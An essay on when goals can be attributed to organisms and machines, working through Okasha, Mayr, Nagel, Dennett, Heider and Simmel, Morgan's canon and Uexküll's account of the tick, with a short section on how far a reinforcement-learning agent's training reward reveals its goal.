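# Attributing goals to simple organisms and to learned AI agents from their behaviour

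## What it means to say that an animal or a machine has a goal

People routinely describe animals and machines by the goals they seem to pursue. They say that a tick on a twig is waiting for a mammal to pass, that a thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, or that a chess program wants to save its queen. In these statements, called goal attributions, the speaker assigns a goal to a behaviour, an organism or a machine. The goal is the state or outcome that the speaker takes the behaviour to be heading towards. Biologists and philosophers have long argued over when such statements are true. The argument now matters in AI research too, where people want to know what a trained program will do in conditions unlike those it was trained in.

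The three examples imply different things. Someone who says the tick is waiting connects its present stillness with a future event that may never happen. Someone who says the thermostat tries to hold 20 degrees is predicting, at a minimum, that it will switch the boiler on when the room cools, whatever the cause. Someone who makes the remark about the chess program is predicting its choice among many legal moves, in a position they may never have seen before. Ordinary speech does not separate these claims about behaviour from the further claim that the tick, the thermostat or the program also contains something that represents the mammal, the temperature or the queen. This is why the biologist Jakob von Uexküll complained in 1934 that talk of goals carries human concerns into simple animals.

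### Three uses of goal language in biology

*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) distinguishes three settings in which biologists attribute goals. In one, they describe a process as directed towards an end, such as a tadpole developing into a frog, a body holding its temperature, or a salmon returning to the stream where it hatched. Describing the tadpole's development this way does not imply that anything in the tadpole wants to become a frog.

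Researchers who study animal behaviour use a narrower notion. They call a behaviour goal-directed only if the animal represents the goal internally and that representation helps to cause the behaviour. An insect flying towards a light has a goal in the broad sense, but in the narrow sense it is the standard example of an animal merely following an instinct. Two biologists who agree on all the facts about the insect can therefore still disagree about whether it has a goal.

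Evolutionary biologists often treat a whole organism as if it were an agent trying to maximise its fitness, roughly its success in leaving descendants. They may say that a female rat kills her malformed young because she knows they will not survive and does not want to waste resources on them. This is a claim about why natural selection favoured the behaviour, and it could be right even if nothing in the rat's brain resembled such a thought.

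For each use, Okasha asks whether the attributions are objectively true, reflect an anthropomorphic bias (the habit of reading human minds into other things), or are a heuristic (a way of speaking that helps research although it is not literally true). He does not give a single answer for all three uses.

Okasha argues that describing organisms as pursuing fitness is a useful heuristic. A worker honeybee that eats the eggs of other workers does not literally want the queen's offspring to be reared; its nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid. But biologists assign functions to traits one at a time, whereas a want belongs to the whole animal, so anyone who speaks of the animal's goal assumes that its traits serve the same end. Okasha calls this unity of purpose. It usually holds, because organisms have evolved ways of suppressing conflict among their own genes, but sometimes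 it fails. An ant infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to swallow it. This behaviour serves the fluke, which needs a sheep to complete its life cycle, so it would be a mistake to explain it by a goal of the ant.

Opinions on represented goals vary widely. The ethologist J. S. Kennedy considered all attribution of conscious mental states to animals anthropomorphic, and his colleague David McFarland denied that even human behaviour is goal-directed. Okasha thinks such attributions are probably true of some animals. If inner representations cause much of what people do, common descent and similar nervous systems are good reason to expect the same in some other species. He also thinks the charge of anthropomorphism is fair in particular cases, since simple mechanisms can produce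 behaviour that looks planned.

He is most doubtful about end-directed processes, whose goals the older theorists assumed were objective. His doubts depend on how a goal differs from a function and on what could make a process goal-directed.

### Goal and function

The function of a trait is the effect for which selection favoured it. Antlers have a function, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is, because antlers do not do anything. For behaviour, function and goal often coincide. If a bird dances to attract mates, it seems to make no difference whether we call attracting mates the function of the dance or its goal.

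The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that the goal of a behaviour can differ from its function. His example was freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. He wrote that the goal of the movement is to keep the surrounding light roughly constant, which an experimenter can establish with artificial lamps. Its function, he wrote, is to keep the oxygen supply constant, since oxygen normally varies with sunlight. Okasha agrees that light is the main cue for the movement but says that oxygen is unlikely to be the benefit. The leading hypothesis is that the plankton avoid predators. Wright's distinction still holds, because the animals respond to light but the benefit comes from something else that varies with it.

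Wright also thought that a function could be a later consequence of the goal, and here Okasha disagrees. Suppose a behaviour *b* brings about a goal *g*, which in turn brings about a benefit *c*:

*b* → *g* → *c*

If *g* leads to *c* and *c* raises fitness, then *g* raises fitness too. One can therefore always call *g* the function, and the choice between *g* and *c* is partly a convention. The goal and the function are clearly distinct only when they are correlated and neither leads to the other, as with light and predators.

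Okasha calls light a cue for the plankton, whereas Wright called it their goal. A lamp experiment shows which variable their movement depends on. To show that constant light is a goal, we would also want to see the plankton compensate, reaching the same light level by different routes and returning to it after a disturbance.

### Mayr's program and Nagel's plasticity

Compensation of that kind is at the centre of one of the two classic accounts of end-directed processes. The other looks inside the organism.

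In his mature view, from 1992, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr set two conditions for a process to have a goal. The process must have an endpoint that stops it when reached, and an evolved program, primarily a set of instructions in DNA, must encode that endpoint and guide the process. On this account, the goal of a bacterium's movement is to reach water with more oxygen, and the goal of meiosis is to produce germ cells with a single set of chromosomes. Mayr required a program because a future state cannot cause present behaviour, but a program that exists before the behaviour starts can. He allowed that learning modifies some programs, which he called open, and he thought that feedback, the correction of a system's own errors, makes such processes more precise but is not essential to them.

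The philosopher Ernest Nagel, writing in 1977, identified goal-directedness by two properties of a system's behaviour. Plasticity means that the system can reach the same end from different starting points or by different routes. Persistence means that it keeps on course despite disturbances, because it makes internal adjustments to compensate for them. His example was the regulation of water in human blood, which the body holds at about 90 per cent. But a marble in a bowl also reaches the bottom from any point on the side, and rolls back after a push, so Nagel added a further condition to exclude outcomes that follow from simple physical law. Okasha finds that condition somewhat obscure.

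Nagel objected to Mayr that the knee reflex is programmed but nobody considers it goal-directed, and that the idea of an open program is unclear. His main objection was that people reliably judge whether an organism has a goal from its behaviour, without observing any program, so the definition should rest on behaviour. Okasha replies that Nagel confuses what makes something goal-directed with how people find out that it is. People can recognise gold by its colour, but its colour is not what makes it gold. Similarly, behaviour can be evidence of a program without being what the word "goal" refers to.

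This answers Nagel but doesn't rescue Mayr's appeal to a genetic program. Okasha thinks the program is at best a metaphor, because gene expression depends heavily on conditions in the environment and the genome is not a fixed store of instructions. But he also thinks that behavioural definitions have failed because the same behaviour fits too many goals, a problem that matters for machines as much as for animals. A purely behavioural definition has trouble excluding the marble and singling out one goal from the several states that a process reliably brings about. It also has trouble with a salmon that is still heading for a home stream that has dried up. People often pursue their goals erratically and give up halfway, so persistence doesn't describe even the clearest cases well.

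Okasha would keep Mayr's appeal to something inside the system. Perhaps goal-directed processes share an inner state that represents the endpoint and helps to bring it about, for instance because the system compares that state with its actual condition and acts to reduce the difference. The representation need not be conscious. It is far from clear whether this could cover a developing tadpole, since one would have to say that the tadpole's genes represent the frog. Okasha concludes that if goal-directed processes share no such factor, they do not form a natural kind, a grouping that researchers discover in nature rather than invent. Knowing how a salmon finds its stream would then not help to explain how a salamander regrows a leg, and people may class the two together only because both look like the work of someone with an aim. Biologists also do not use the term much. A database search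 found 14,105 articles up to 2021 with "goal-directed" or "goal-directedness" in the title, abstract or keywords, of which 198 appeared in biology journals.

### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. One can take the physical stance and work out the outcome from the thing's material and the laws of physics. One can take the design stance, ignoring the material and assuming that the thing will do what it was designed to do, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. Or one can take the intentional stance and treat the thing as a rational agent. One then works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, then which desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals.

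Assuming that a chess computer wants to win may be the only practical way to predict its moves. A typical position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable, and an opponent who makes this assumption can ignore the rest. Dennett extends the method to thermostats and to clams, which keep their shells shut until they are "convinced" that the danger has passed. He holds that any system is a believer in the full sense of the word if this method reliably yields many predictions of its behaviour.

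Treating a chess computer as having beliefs and desires yields predictions that one could not practically get in any other way. One could also say that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and desires above all to remain there. The lectern does remain there, so an obvious objection is that the strategy works on everything. Dennett answers that the lectern prediction adds nothing, because everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put and made up the beliefs and desires to match.

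That answer seems to make belief depend on how clever the observer is. Dennett considers a case from Robert Nozick, in which Martians predict all human behaviour from particle physics without using the concept of belief. He replies that they would miss real patterns. A stockbroker can order 500 shares through countless combinations of finger movements and vocal sounds, all with the same effect on the market. Someone who sees only the particles cannot notice what these combinations have in common. The observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it then works is objective.

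Dennett thinks goals come in degrees, and he puts the thermostat at the bottom of the scale. The same device could regulate the volume of water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in it is specifically about warmth. If it gained several ways of sensing cold, and could buy its own fuel and check the draught-proofing, fewer and fewer other jobs would suit it. On this view, the attribution of a goal becomes more definite as the system interacts with the world in more varied ways. Researchers have since put versions of the idea into formulas. Okasha is sympathetic to the idea that there is no sharp line, and points out that there can still be clear cases at both ends.

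### Seeing goals too readily

People adopt the intentional stance so easily that its appeal in a given case proves little. The standard demonstration is a silent film, about two and a half minutes long, that Heider and Simmel showed to groups of undergraduate women in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move about near a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel made it by moving cardboard cut-outs slightly between exposures.

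They asked the first group, of 34, only to write down what happened. One woman described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 saw living beings, mostly people and in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, two men fight over a girl, who escapes with the man she prefers while the other smashes up the house in a rage. In the second group, 35 of 36 called the large triangle aggressive or something close to it. Because they had been told to treat the shapes as persons, this result shows how far viewers agree about the characters, but not whether they would have seen characters unprompted. A third group watched the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, though their stories varied far more.

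Only the first group in this study provides evidence that people attribute goals unprompted, and that group was small and socially narrow. Even so, *Perception in dynamic scenes* (2019) describes the film's observers as interpreting the shapes "almost inevitably" as rational agents. Some of those observers may have been recognising a story that the film-makers had put there, since Heider and Simmel's own outline of the scenes includes a fight and a chase. But the cardboard shapes had no goals of their own, and a few minutes of suitable movement were enough to suggest jealousy. Anyone who used the plot to predict the triangle's next move would be predicting what Heider and Simmel had chosen to make it do.

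Fifty years earlier, the British polymath Conwy Lloyd Morgan had proposed a rule against such mistakes. Morgan's canon, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) gives it from his 1894 book, forbids interpreting an action as the outcome of a "higher psychical faculty" if a lower one can account for it. For example, Morgan's dog could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head, and Morgan knew that it had learned the trick after first lifting the latch by accident. A passer-by might have thought the dog understood how the latch worked.

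Caution is needed because people know only one mind directly. Morgan, in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, imagines a chronometer that can reason about other timepieces. It would assume that they all worked as it does, and would credit a clock driven by falling weights with a mainspring. If it could open the cases, it would recognise other chronometers as its own kind, but would decline to give an opinion on a kitchen clock, with its weights and pendulum. Morgan took the same attitude to insects, whose nervous systems are built differently from those of vertebrates, and confined his book to the higher vertebrates.

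Researchers still disagree about what Morgan's canon demands. Many treat it as a rule of simplicity, although Morgan warned that a simple explanation need not be true, and different measures of simplicity can favour opposite conclusions. Because chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, the hypothesis with the fewest evolutionary changes may be that they have a richer, more human-like mind. Others read the canon as a guard against anthropomorphism that requires researchers to show first that basic mechanisms cannot produce the behaviour. Some philosophers would drop it because they see it as an obstacle to research. The OECS entry suggests a modest use that seems hard to fault, which is to require researchers to rule out a simple mechanism when there is independent reason to think the species has it.

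Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* reach their prey by detours, losing sight of it on the way. Before setting out, they appear to scan the terrain, as if choosing a route. According to the psychologist Louise Barrett, whose account Okasha follows, experiments reveal no planning. The spider moves at each moment according to whether it sees horizontal lines, and in ordinary surroundings this rule leads it along the most direct route. The intentional stance, which treats the spider as having beliefs and goals, would have predicted the detour correctly, but would presumably have failed once an experimenter rearranged the lines.

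### Programs, rewards and policies

The same test, a change in the situation, applies to the game-playing program. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, an essay from the debate about AI risk, compares two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly and make identical moves. One uses the minimax algorithm, which works through the possible continuations, assumes that the opponent always makes the best reply, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up its move in a giant table. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the minimax program still plays perfectly, because it reads the rules before it searches, while the table program keeps making rows of three. On this account, saying that a program is trying to win is a way of predicting what it will do in circumstances that nobody has yet observed. The essay acknowledges a problem much like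 the one raised by Dennett's lectern. The table could be said to have the goal of playing exactly the moves it contains, and the essay has no theory that excludes such goals, only the sense that they should not count.

Many of the programs that people now ask this question about learned their behaviour by reinforcement learning. At each step the program, or agent, receives information about its situation, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Its designers define the reward, which in a board game might be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, often written π(*a* | *s*), the probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*. In many current systems a neural network computes these probabilities from a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. The agent starts out acting more or less at random. A common kind of training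 algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more reward than expected more probable in similar situations, and those that led to less reward less probable. Since a good move may bring reward only much later, the algorithm scores an action taken at time *t* by the rewards that follow it, *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. When training ends, the designers usually freeze the weights, and the agent goes on acting whether or not anyone still computes a reward. High reward during training shows what training selected the policy for, which is its function. It doesn't show whether the network inside works more like the minimax program or more like the table. Nor does it show whether the agent pursues the reward's target or, like the plankton with their light, something that happened to go along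 with that target.

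## The tick: Uexküll's case for speaking of plans instead of goals

In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, first published in German in 1934, Uexküll (2010) describes the tick as lying in wait for its prey, but he withdraws the phrase some forty pages later. He chose the tick because zoologists had studied it so closely that he thought he could list everything it responds to, and the list was very short.

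In Uexküll's account, the adult female tick is a millimetre or two long, blind and deaf. After mating, she climbs to the tip of a branch, guided by her skin's sensitivity to light, and hangs there until a mammal passes underneath. Three episodes follow, each of which Uexküll calls a functional cycle.

The skin glands of mammals give off butyric acid, which smells of rancid butter. The smell is the cue for the tick to let go of the branch. If she falls on the mammal she strikes its hair, and the touch of the hair takes over from the smell as the cue. It sets her running about. When she comes to a bare patch of skin, warmth takes over from touch, and she bores in and pumps herself full of blood until she is the size of a pea. Then she drops to the ground, lays her eggs and dies. If she lands on something cold instead, she has missed, and she climbs back up to her perch. (Elsewhere in the chapter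 Uexküll puts warmth before touch. In both versions, each act brings the tick into contact with the cue for the next one.)

He generalises this into a scheme for all animals. An animal perceives a feature of some object and acts on the same object, and the act ends the feature that prompted it. In the tick's case, though, the tick's response to the butyric acid ends but the smell does not. The mammal still smells of it after the tick lands, and the smell is presumably stronger in the hair than on the branch. So even in this simple animal, the effect of one cue depends on whether another is present.

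Experimenters had also offered ticks various liquids under an artificial membrane. The ticks bored through and drank whatever they found, as long as it was at the right temperature. Uexküll took this to mean that ticks have no sense of taste. It also means that they drink in response to warmth rather than to blood.

The three cues and the three acts make up the tick's *Umwelt*, the part of its surroundings that it can perceive and act on. A mammal has hundreds of effects on its surroundings, but the tick responds only to the three that serve as cues. Uexküll thought this poverty was an advantage, because an animal with so little to respond to acts with great certainty.

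Uexküll reports that the zoological institute in Rostock had kept ticks alive that had not eaten for eighteen years. He compares their condition to sleep, and suggests that time stands still for the tick until the smell of butyric acid sets it going again. He distrusts the word "wait" to describe this state because nothing in his description of the tick corresponds to what a person does when waiting. A person waiting for a bus looks down the road, grows impatient and may give up.

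Tick biologists would now correct much of this picture. The common European tick, *Ixodes ricinus*, clings to a stem, stretches out its front legs and grabs an animal that brushes past. It does not leap onto its host and does not normally drop onto it. An organ on its front legs responds to carbon dioxide, several components of body odour and heat, so butyric acid is not the sole trigger Uexküll took it to be. Ticks also have taste receptors on their mouthparts. While waiting for a host, a tick that is drying out climbs down to the damp litter on the ground, takes up water from the air and later climbs up again, so it does not sleep through the whole wait. An *Ixodes* could not survive anywhere near the eighteen years without food that Uexküll reports for ticks in Rostock. He doesn't name their species, but soft ticks, a different family, can go without food for years.

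These corrections show that the tick's Umwelt contains more than three features and that its waiting depends on its own condition as well as on what passes by, but none of them implies that the tick has a goal.

### A subject without a goal

Uexküll reduces the tick's life to three reflexes but insists that the tick is not a machine. He argues the point as a dispute between a physiologist and a biologist. In the physiologist's account of the reflex arc, a sense organ admits certain influences, such as butyric acid or heat, nerve cells pass the excitation on, and a muscle moves a leg. The arc transmits motion as any machine does, the physiologist holds, and nobody inside operates it.

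Uexküll's biologist replies that cells pass on stimuli, not motion. A bell's clapper rings the bell only if someone swings it in a certain way, and it reacts to heat or acid like any other piece of metal. A muscle contracts in response to every kind of interference. The physiologist Johannes Müller had similarly shown in the nineteenth century that light, pressure and electric current all produce a sensation of light when they act on the optic nerve. Uexküll concludes that every living cell is a "machine operator" that perceives and acts in its own way, and that the tick as a whole is a subject at the centre of its own world.

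This is not a good argument. A burglar alarm also makes the same noise whether a burglar, a cat or a draught moves the door, and nobody thinks it has an operator inside. Uexküll makes a stronger point when he asks why the tick responds to these three features of a mammal and to no others. The answer depends on how the tick is organised, so nobody could find it by examining the mammal. But the same question applies to a smoke alarm, which responds to only one or two of the many effects of a fire.

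Feiten (2022), in *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt*, explains that Uexküll uses the word Umwelt in two ways and often does not make clear which he means. It can mean the features of its surroundings that an animal responds to, which researchers can determine by experiment, or the animal's own experience, about which they can only speculate. The work on ticks supports claims about what the tick responds to, but Uexküll goes further when he calls the tick a subject.

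Uexküll can consistently call the tick a subject and deny that it has a goal. By a subject he means something that perceives and acts, whether or not it has an aim in view.

The physiologist Jacques Loeb had been trying to rid zoology of goals since the 1880s, but he wanted to replace them with physics and chemistry. He explained much of animal behaviour by tropisms, movements that a stimulus forces on the body. If light falls more strongly on one side of a symmetrical animal, the muscles on the two sides work unequally and the animal turns. It stops turning once both sides receive equal light, then moves straight towards the light or away from it.

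Loeb's best-known case was the brown-tail moth caterpillar, which leaves its winter nest hungry and crawls up to the tips of the branches, where the first leaves open. It looks as if it is searching for food. Loeb put such caterpillars in a glass tube with one end towards the light and placed leaves near the other end. They crawled to the bright end and stayed there until they starved.

Uexküll could have used this experiment himself, and he and Loeb agreed that the caterpillar is not seeking leaves. They disagreed about what a complete explanation would contain. Loeb thought it was enough to explain how light acts on the muscles, and the same kind of explanation would cover a plant bending towards a window. Uexküll accepted that the tick's three reflexes have physical and chemical causes, but thought that stopping there missed the problem. He also wanted to know which features of an animal's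 surroundings matter to it, and how its separate responses fit together into a life.

Uexküll uses hermit crabs to show what he thought was missing. The crabs live in empty snail shells and carry sea anemones on the shells for protection against squid. Researchers presented the same kind of anemone to crabs in three conditions. A crab that had lost its anemones planted the new one on its shell. A crab that had also lost its shell tried, without success, to crawl inside the anemone. A crab that had gone hungry began to eat it. Uexküll says the anemone has a different meaning for the crab in each mood.

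So the cue alone does not determine what the animal does. Loeb could have accepted this, since he knew that his caterpillars stop crawling towards the light once they have eaten, and he attributed the change to body chemistry. The crab's behaviour also fits three inherited rules, each of which applies in one bodily condition. But the crab treats the same object differently depending on what it lacks, which makes it harder to describe without mentioning needs than Uexküll's tick.

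### The evidence in "Goal and Plan"

In a chapter called "Goal and Plan", Uexküll argues that because people drag themselves through life from one goal to the next, they take it for granted that animals live the same way. He considers this a fundamental mistake that has misled research. Nobody, he says, would think of attributing a goal to an earthworm or a sea urchin. Yet he himself had written that the tick lies in wait, and so had unintentionally read everyday human concerns into its life. He allows that some actions of the highest mammals may turn out to be directed at goals. For other animals, he offers a series of observations meant to leave no doubt that their actions are not.

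Uexküll drew on another researcher's report about the hearing of moths. A moth responds to the sound of a rubbed glass stopper as it does to a bat's high-pitched call. According to Uexküll, brightly coloured species fly away at the sound, while species with protective colouring settle. No moth has ever seen its own colouring, so it cannot be choosing the tactic that suits it.

The story is doubtful as biology. Bats find moths in the dark by echo, which nobody knew in 1934, so camouflage would not hide a moth from them. From the 1950s the physiologist Kenneth Roeder found that moths' responses depend on how loud the sound is. Many turn away from faint ultrasound, as from a distant bat, and dive or tumble when it is loud. Even if Uexküll had been right about the colours, he would have shown only that the moth does not use knowledge of its own appearance to work out its tactic. It might still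 have the goal of escaping the bat.

Uexküll's next case comes from the French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre, who placed a female emperor moth on a sheet of white paper, where she moved her abdomen. He then put her under a glass bell jar beside the paper. That night many males flew in through the window and crowded onto the paper. Fabre could not discover what drew them to it. Biologists now know that female moths release a scent, and the paper had evidently absorbed some of it.

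In the experiment with grasshoppers and crickets, one insect sang in front of a microphone while members of the opposite sex gathered around a loudspeaker in another room. They ignored a second singer nearby, which they could see but not hear because it was under a bell jar. In crickets the males sing, so the listeners must have been females. This result is well established, and biologists now routinely use loudspeakers to study how female crickets find a mate.

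Uexküll expected readers to accept that insects have no goals but to insist that a mother hen has one when she rushes to help a chick in trouble. If someone ties a chick by the foot, it peeps loudly, and the hen runs towards the sound with her feathers ruffled even when she cannot see the chick. When she sees it, she pecks furiously at an opponent that isn't there. But if the tied chick is under a bell jar in front of her, where she can see it struggle but cannot hear it, she takes no notice.

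Uexküll's explanation is that a chick usually peeps this way when an enemy has seized it. The hen's pecking drives the enemy off and the peeping stops, so her action removes the cue that prompted it. The sight of a chick flapping silently does not prompt her to act.

Another hen, of a black breed, had hatched one egg of her own breed along with a clutch of eggs from a white breed. When the black chick peeped, she ran to its aid, but when she noticed it among the white chicks, she attacked it. Uexküll concludes that the chick's call and its appearance belonged to two different functional cycles, and that the hen had never combined them into a single object.

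### What a misfire can show

In each case, the experimenter separates a cue from the mate that produces it. In nature, the song comes from the singer and the scent from the female, so an observer cannot tell whether the insect is approaching the cue or the mate. If the separated animal follows the cue instead of the mate, Uexküll infers that it was not pursuing a goal. The experiments show that sound controls the crickets' approach and scent controls the emperor moths', but it is less clear whether they rule out a goal.

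A person who gets up to answer the door because a bell rang in a television play has also followed a cue that didn't come from its usual source. He still has the goal of letting visitors in, but he falsely believes that one has arrived. *Mental Misrepresentation in Non-human Psychopathology* gives the example of someone who sits at a bus stop that the bus no longer serves. Waiting there is futile, but it makes sense if we suppose that he is mistaken about the timetable. One could likewise say that the cricket wants a mate and believes that there is one at the loudspeaker.

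This reply is a little too easy. If we may invent a belief to match every failure, no behaviour could ever count against the goal, and we could just as well say that Dennett's lectern wants to stay where it is. The false belief should come from evidence that would ordinarily be good, and it should change when better evidence arrives, as it does when the man finds nobody at the door and goes back to his chair.

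One can also describe the cricket's goal more narrowly, as reaching the song. Crickets that reach the loudspeaker have then achieved their goal, and there is no mistake to explain. As with Wright's plankton and their light, one would want to know whether the crickets take different routes to the song when something blocks the way, but Uexküll says only that they gathered at the loudspeaker.

The hen at the bell jar supports Uexküll better. If an animal represents the condition it is trying to bring about, different signs that this condition is lacking should lead it to act in much the same way. A parent who wanted to rescue a child, for example, would respond to the sight of it struggling as well as to its cries. The hen responded to the chick's cries but ignored its flapping. She may not have recognised flapping as distress, but then she was not keeping track of the chick's safety in the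 way an onlooker would assume.

Uexküll's argument from the black chick is less persuasive. He calls the hen's conduct senseless because she attacks her own flesh and blood. But she had hatched a brood that was almost entirely white, and had no obvious means of knowing which egg she had laid. Uexküll is judging her by a goal he has supplied himself, the protection of her biological offspring. Oedipus killed his father without knowing who he was, and that does not show that he lacked goals. Saying that the hen wants to protect the chick does, however, assume that she recognised the calling chick and the black chick as the same animal, and the experiment makes that unlikely.

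So the misfires are evidence, to different degrees, against particular goals and particular representations. They are weaker evidence against goals in Okasha's broad sense, which do not require a representation.

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, give a general reason for thinking that goal-directed behaviour must sometimes misfire. They start with blood clotting, whose goal is to prevent a dangerous loss of blood. Platelets, the cell fragments that begin a clot, have no receptor for injury. They respond to a short, repeated sequence of three amino acids in the protein collagen, which a damaged vessel wall exposes to the blood. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker, meaning something distinct from the object or event that matters but connected with it reliably enough for the organism to use it to reach the goal.

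Other markers end an action. Food takes hours to reach the tissues, so an animal that ate until its tissues had enough would eat far too much. Animals stop eating partly because their stomachs are stretched. This is close to Uexküll's functional cycle, in which one feature starts an action and a later change stops it.

An organism that responds to markers can make a mistake whenever a marker appears without the thing it stands for. Platelets exposed to the same sequence on a fatty deposit in an artery start a clot that may block the vessel. Toads approach a small rectangle moving lengthwise, as a worm would. Predators and parasites exploit the same weakness. The Venus flytrap smells of food to a fly, and some harmful bacteria smell of food to the worm *C. elegans*. Hill and colleagues conclude that mistakes and mimicry are possible only because organisms respond to markers and not to the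 objects themselves.

If they are right, Uexküll's inference does not hold in general. The loudspeaker and the scented paper each present a marker without its object, which can happen to any animal that relies on its senses, including humans. Hill and colleagues defend this reading against philosophers who objected that, when immune cells attack the body's own tissue, destroying that tissue would have to count as their goal. They answer that the goal is still to destroy germs, and that the attack is misdirected because the cells cannot tell the tissue's marker from the germs' marker.

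But this argument depends on already knowing the organism's goal. Hill and colleagues define a marker by starting with an object towards which the organism's behaviour is already directed for the sake of a goal, and a response counts as a mistake only relative to that goal. The toad's response to the rectangle is a mistake if its goal is to catch worms, but not if its goal is to approach things that move lengthwise. Hill and colleagues settle such cases by appealing to what organisms need to survive, such as finding food, avoiding predators and keeping their blood inside their vessels. They think it is enough if everyone agrees that these are goals. That is a reasonable starting point for biology, but it makes a goal very similar to what this report calls a function. A smoke alarm that goes off over burnt toast has also made a mistake, judged by its function.

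They also do not claim that the toad or the platelet *has* a goal. They want to describe goal-directed behaviour without deciding what goes on inside, and they criticise other writers for treating "goal-directed" and "having a goal" as the same thing. They therefore disagree with Uexküll less than it seems. They do not dispute his view that the cricket sets itself no aim, only adding that its approach serves an end and can fail to reach it, which he would have attributed to the plan.

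We may learn more from what an animal does after a misfire than from the misfire itself. *Foundations of human spatial problem solving* distinguishes errors in following a rule from errors in pursuing a goal. Someone following a rule errs by not giving the prescribed response, whatever the result, while someone pursuing a goal errs if the desired state does not come about, and can then take corrective action. By the standard of a rule, the crickets at the loudspeaker have made no error. If they were pursuing a mate, they should eventually leave and try something else.

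Uexküll does not report how long Fabre's moths stayed on the paper or what they did next. He does say that the tick climbs back up after landing on cold ground. This restarts the old sequence, though it looks like a correction, and he gives no sign that a tick behaves any differently after ten such landings than after one.

*C. elegans* behaves differently. Hill and colleagues describe worms that at first approach the smell of harmful bacteria, then learn to avoid it after becoming infected. This learning is a reason to say that the earlier approach was a mistake from the worm's point of view, and not only from the observer's. It still does not show that the worm represents food as its goal, since the infection may simply have changed its response to the smell. Psychologists devised the devaluation test to tell these possibilities apart. They make an outcome unappealing and watch whether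 the animal stops working for it at once.

### Nature's plan

Uexküll sees order in the behaviour of both the tick and the moth. The tick's three responses fit each other and fit the mammal, and he calls this fit a plan. A plan is the way an animal's body and responses belong together, and the animal need not know or intend it. He warns that it is "neither a force nor a material substance". He writes that even the best plan will not drive in a nail without a hammer, but that someone with a hammer and no plan will hit his own fingers.

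Uexküll wanted "plan" to replace "instinct" as well as "goal". An acorn needs no instinct to become an oak, and bone cells do not work by instinct when they form a bone. He thought that if a plan is enough to explain these, it is also enough to explain a spider's web or a bird's nest. In the introduction to the English edition, Dorion Sagan retells one of Uexküll's examples. The larva of a certain beetle bores an exit tunnel in a young pea while it is still soft. The pea later hardens, and without the tunnel the adult beetle would be trapped inside. The larva has never been an adult and knows nothing about hard peas, yet it does what a larva with foresight would do.

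The term "plan" is useful for describing such cases because it lets us say that the tunnel serves the adult's escape without saying that the larva is trying to provide for it. The term becomes problematic when we ask where the plan comes from.

Uexküll's views on plans changed over time and are hard to reconcile. *From protoplasm to Umwelt* (Cheung, 2004) reports that in 1905 he described each animal as a well-ordered bundle of reflexes, and thought that biologists also had to refer to a construction plan because the reflexes work together so effectively. In 1921 he wrote that plans are only the form in which people recognise the effects of an entirely unknown factor in nature. But Cheung also reports that he called an organism's plan active and creative, unlike a machine's plan, which merely represents how the parts connect.

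Uexküll took the second view largely because of experiments on embryos. In the 1890s the zoologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea-urchin embryo, and each grew into a small but complete larva. A machine cut in two would have left two useless halves, so Uexküll inferred that something other than the material structure must be directing development. Driesch's embryos are a clear example of what Nagel would later call plasticity. Uexküll's main evidence for plans is therefore the kind of behaviour that other theorists have taken as the mark of a goal.

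Kant held that people cannot help judging organisms as if they were made for a purpose, and that this judgement guides research but does not give knowledge of how organisms came about. Hemann (2023), in *Sinnlichkeit and Planmäßigkeit*, shows that Uexküll dropped the "as if" and believed experimental biology had proved that living things are themselves purposive. This does not seem to remove human concerns from nature, since Uexküll takes the goal away from the tick but gives something very like a goal to Nature, which he also describes as dealing with difficulties and ruling over the building of nests. Sagan remarks that most modern readers will find this too close to creationism, and the translator, Joseph O'Neil, describes Uexküll's criticism of Darwin as an argument from design.

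Hoffmeyer (2004), though sympathetic to Uexküll, puts the objection most directly in *Uexküllian Planmässigkeit*. He asks how the plan arose and what sustains it if animals have no goals of their own and natural selection does not explain why they fit their surroundings. He also worries that a plan laid down in advance would reduce evolution to the unfolding of what was already settled.

The simplest repair is to replace the plan with natural selection, which Uexküll refused to do. Larvae that happened to bore tunnels left more offspring than larvae that did not. Beetle larvae now bore tunnels because tunnels helped earlier beetles reproduce, so nobody needed to foresee anything. The plan then becomes a set of functions. Almost everything Uexküll says about how the tick's cues and acts fit together still holds, and so does his warning that a useful result is no evidence of an intention to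 produce it.

Hoffmeyer thinks selection is only part of the answer, because it presupposes organisms that already act on their own behalf. He illustrates this with an experiment by the embryologist Hans Spemann, who partly tied off a salamander egg and obtained an animal with two heads and one trunk. A small crustacean caught by either head ended up in the same intestine, but one head still pushed the other away with its forelegs. Spemann spoke of two egotisms in place of one, and Hoffmeyer argues that some such self-interest must go back to the first living things.

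The salamander's response can also be read as another misfire. In an ordinary salamander, food that goes into another mouth is lost, so selection would favour pushing rivals away, and the response persists in an animal where it has become pointless. Like the other misfires, it leaves open what the animal was trying to do. Hoffmeyer's broad notion of a goal would include even a bacterium that swims towards a higher concentration of nutrients. Although biochemists can largely explain how it does this, Hoffmeyer thinks the word "goal" adds something to their explanation, because the chemistry accounts for each step but not for why the whole system is organised to obtain food.

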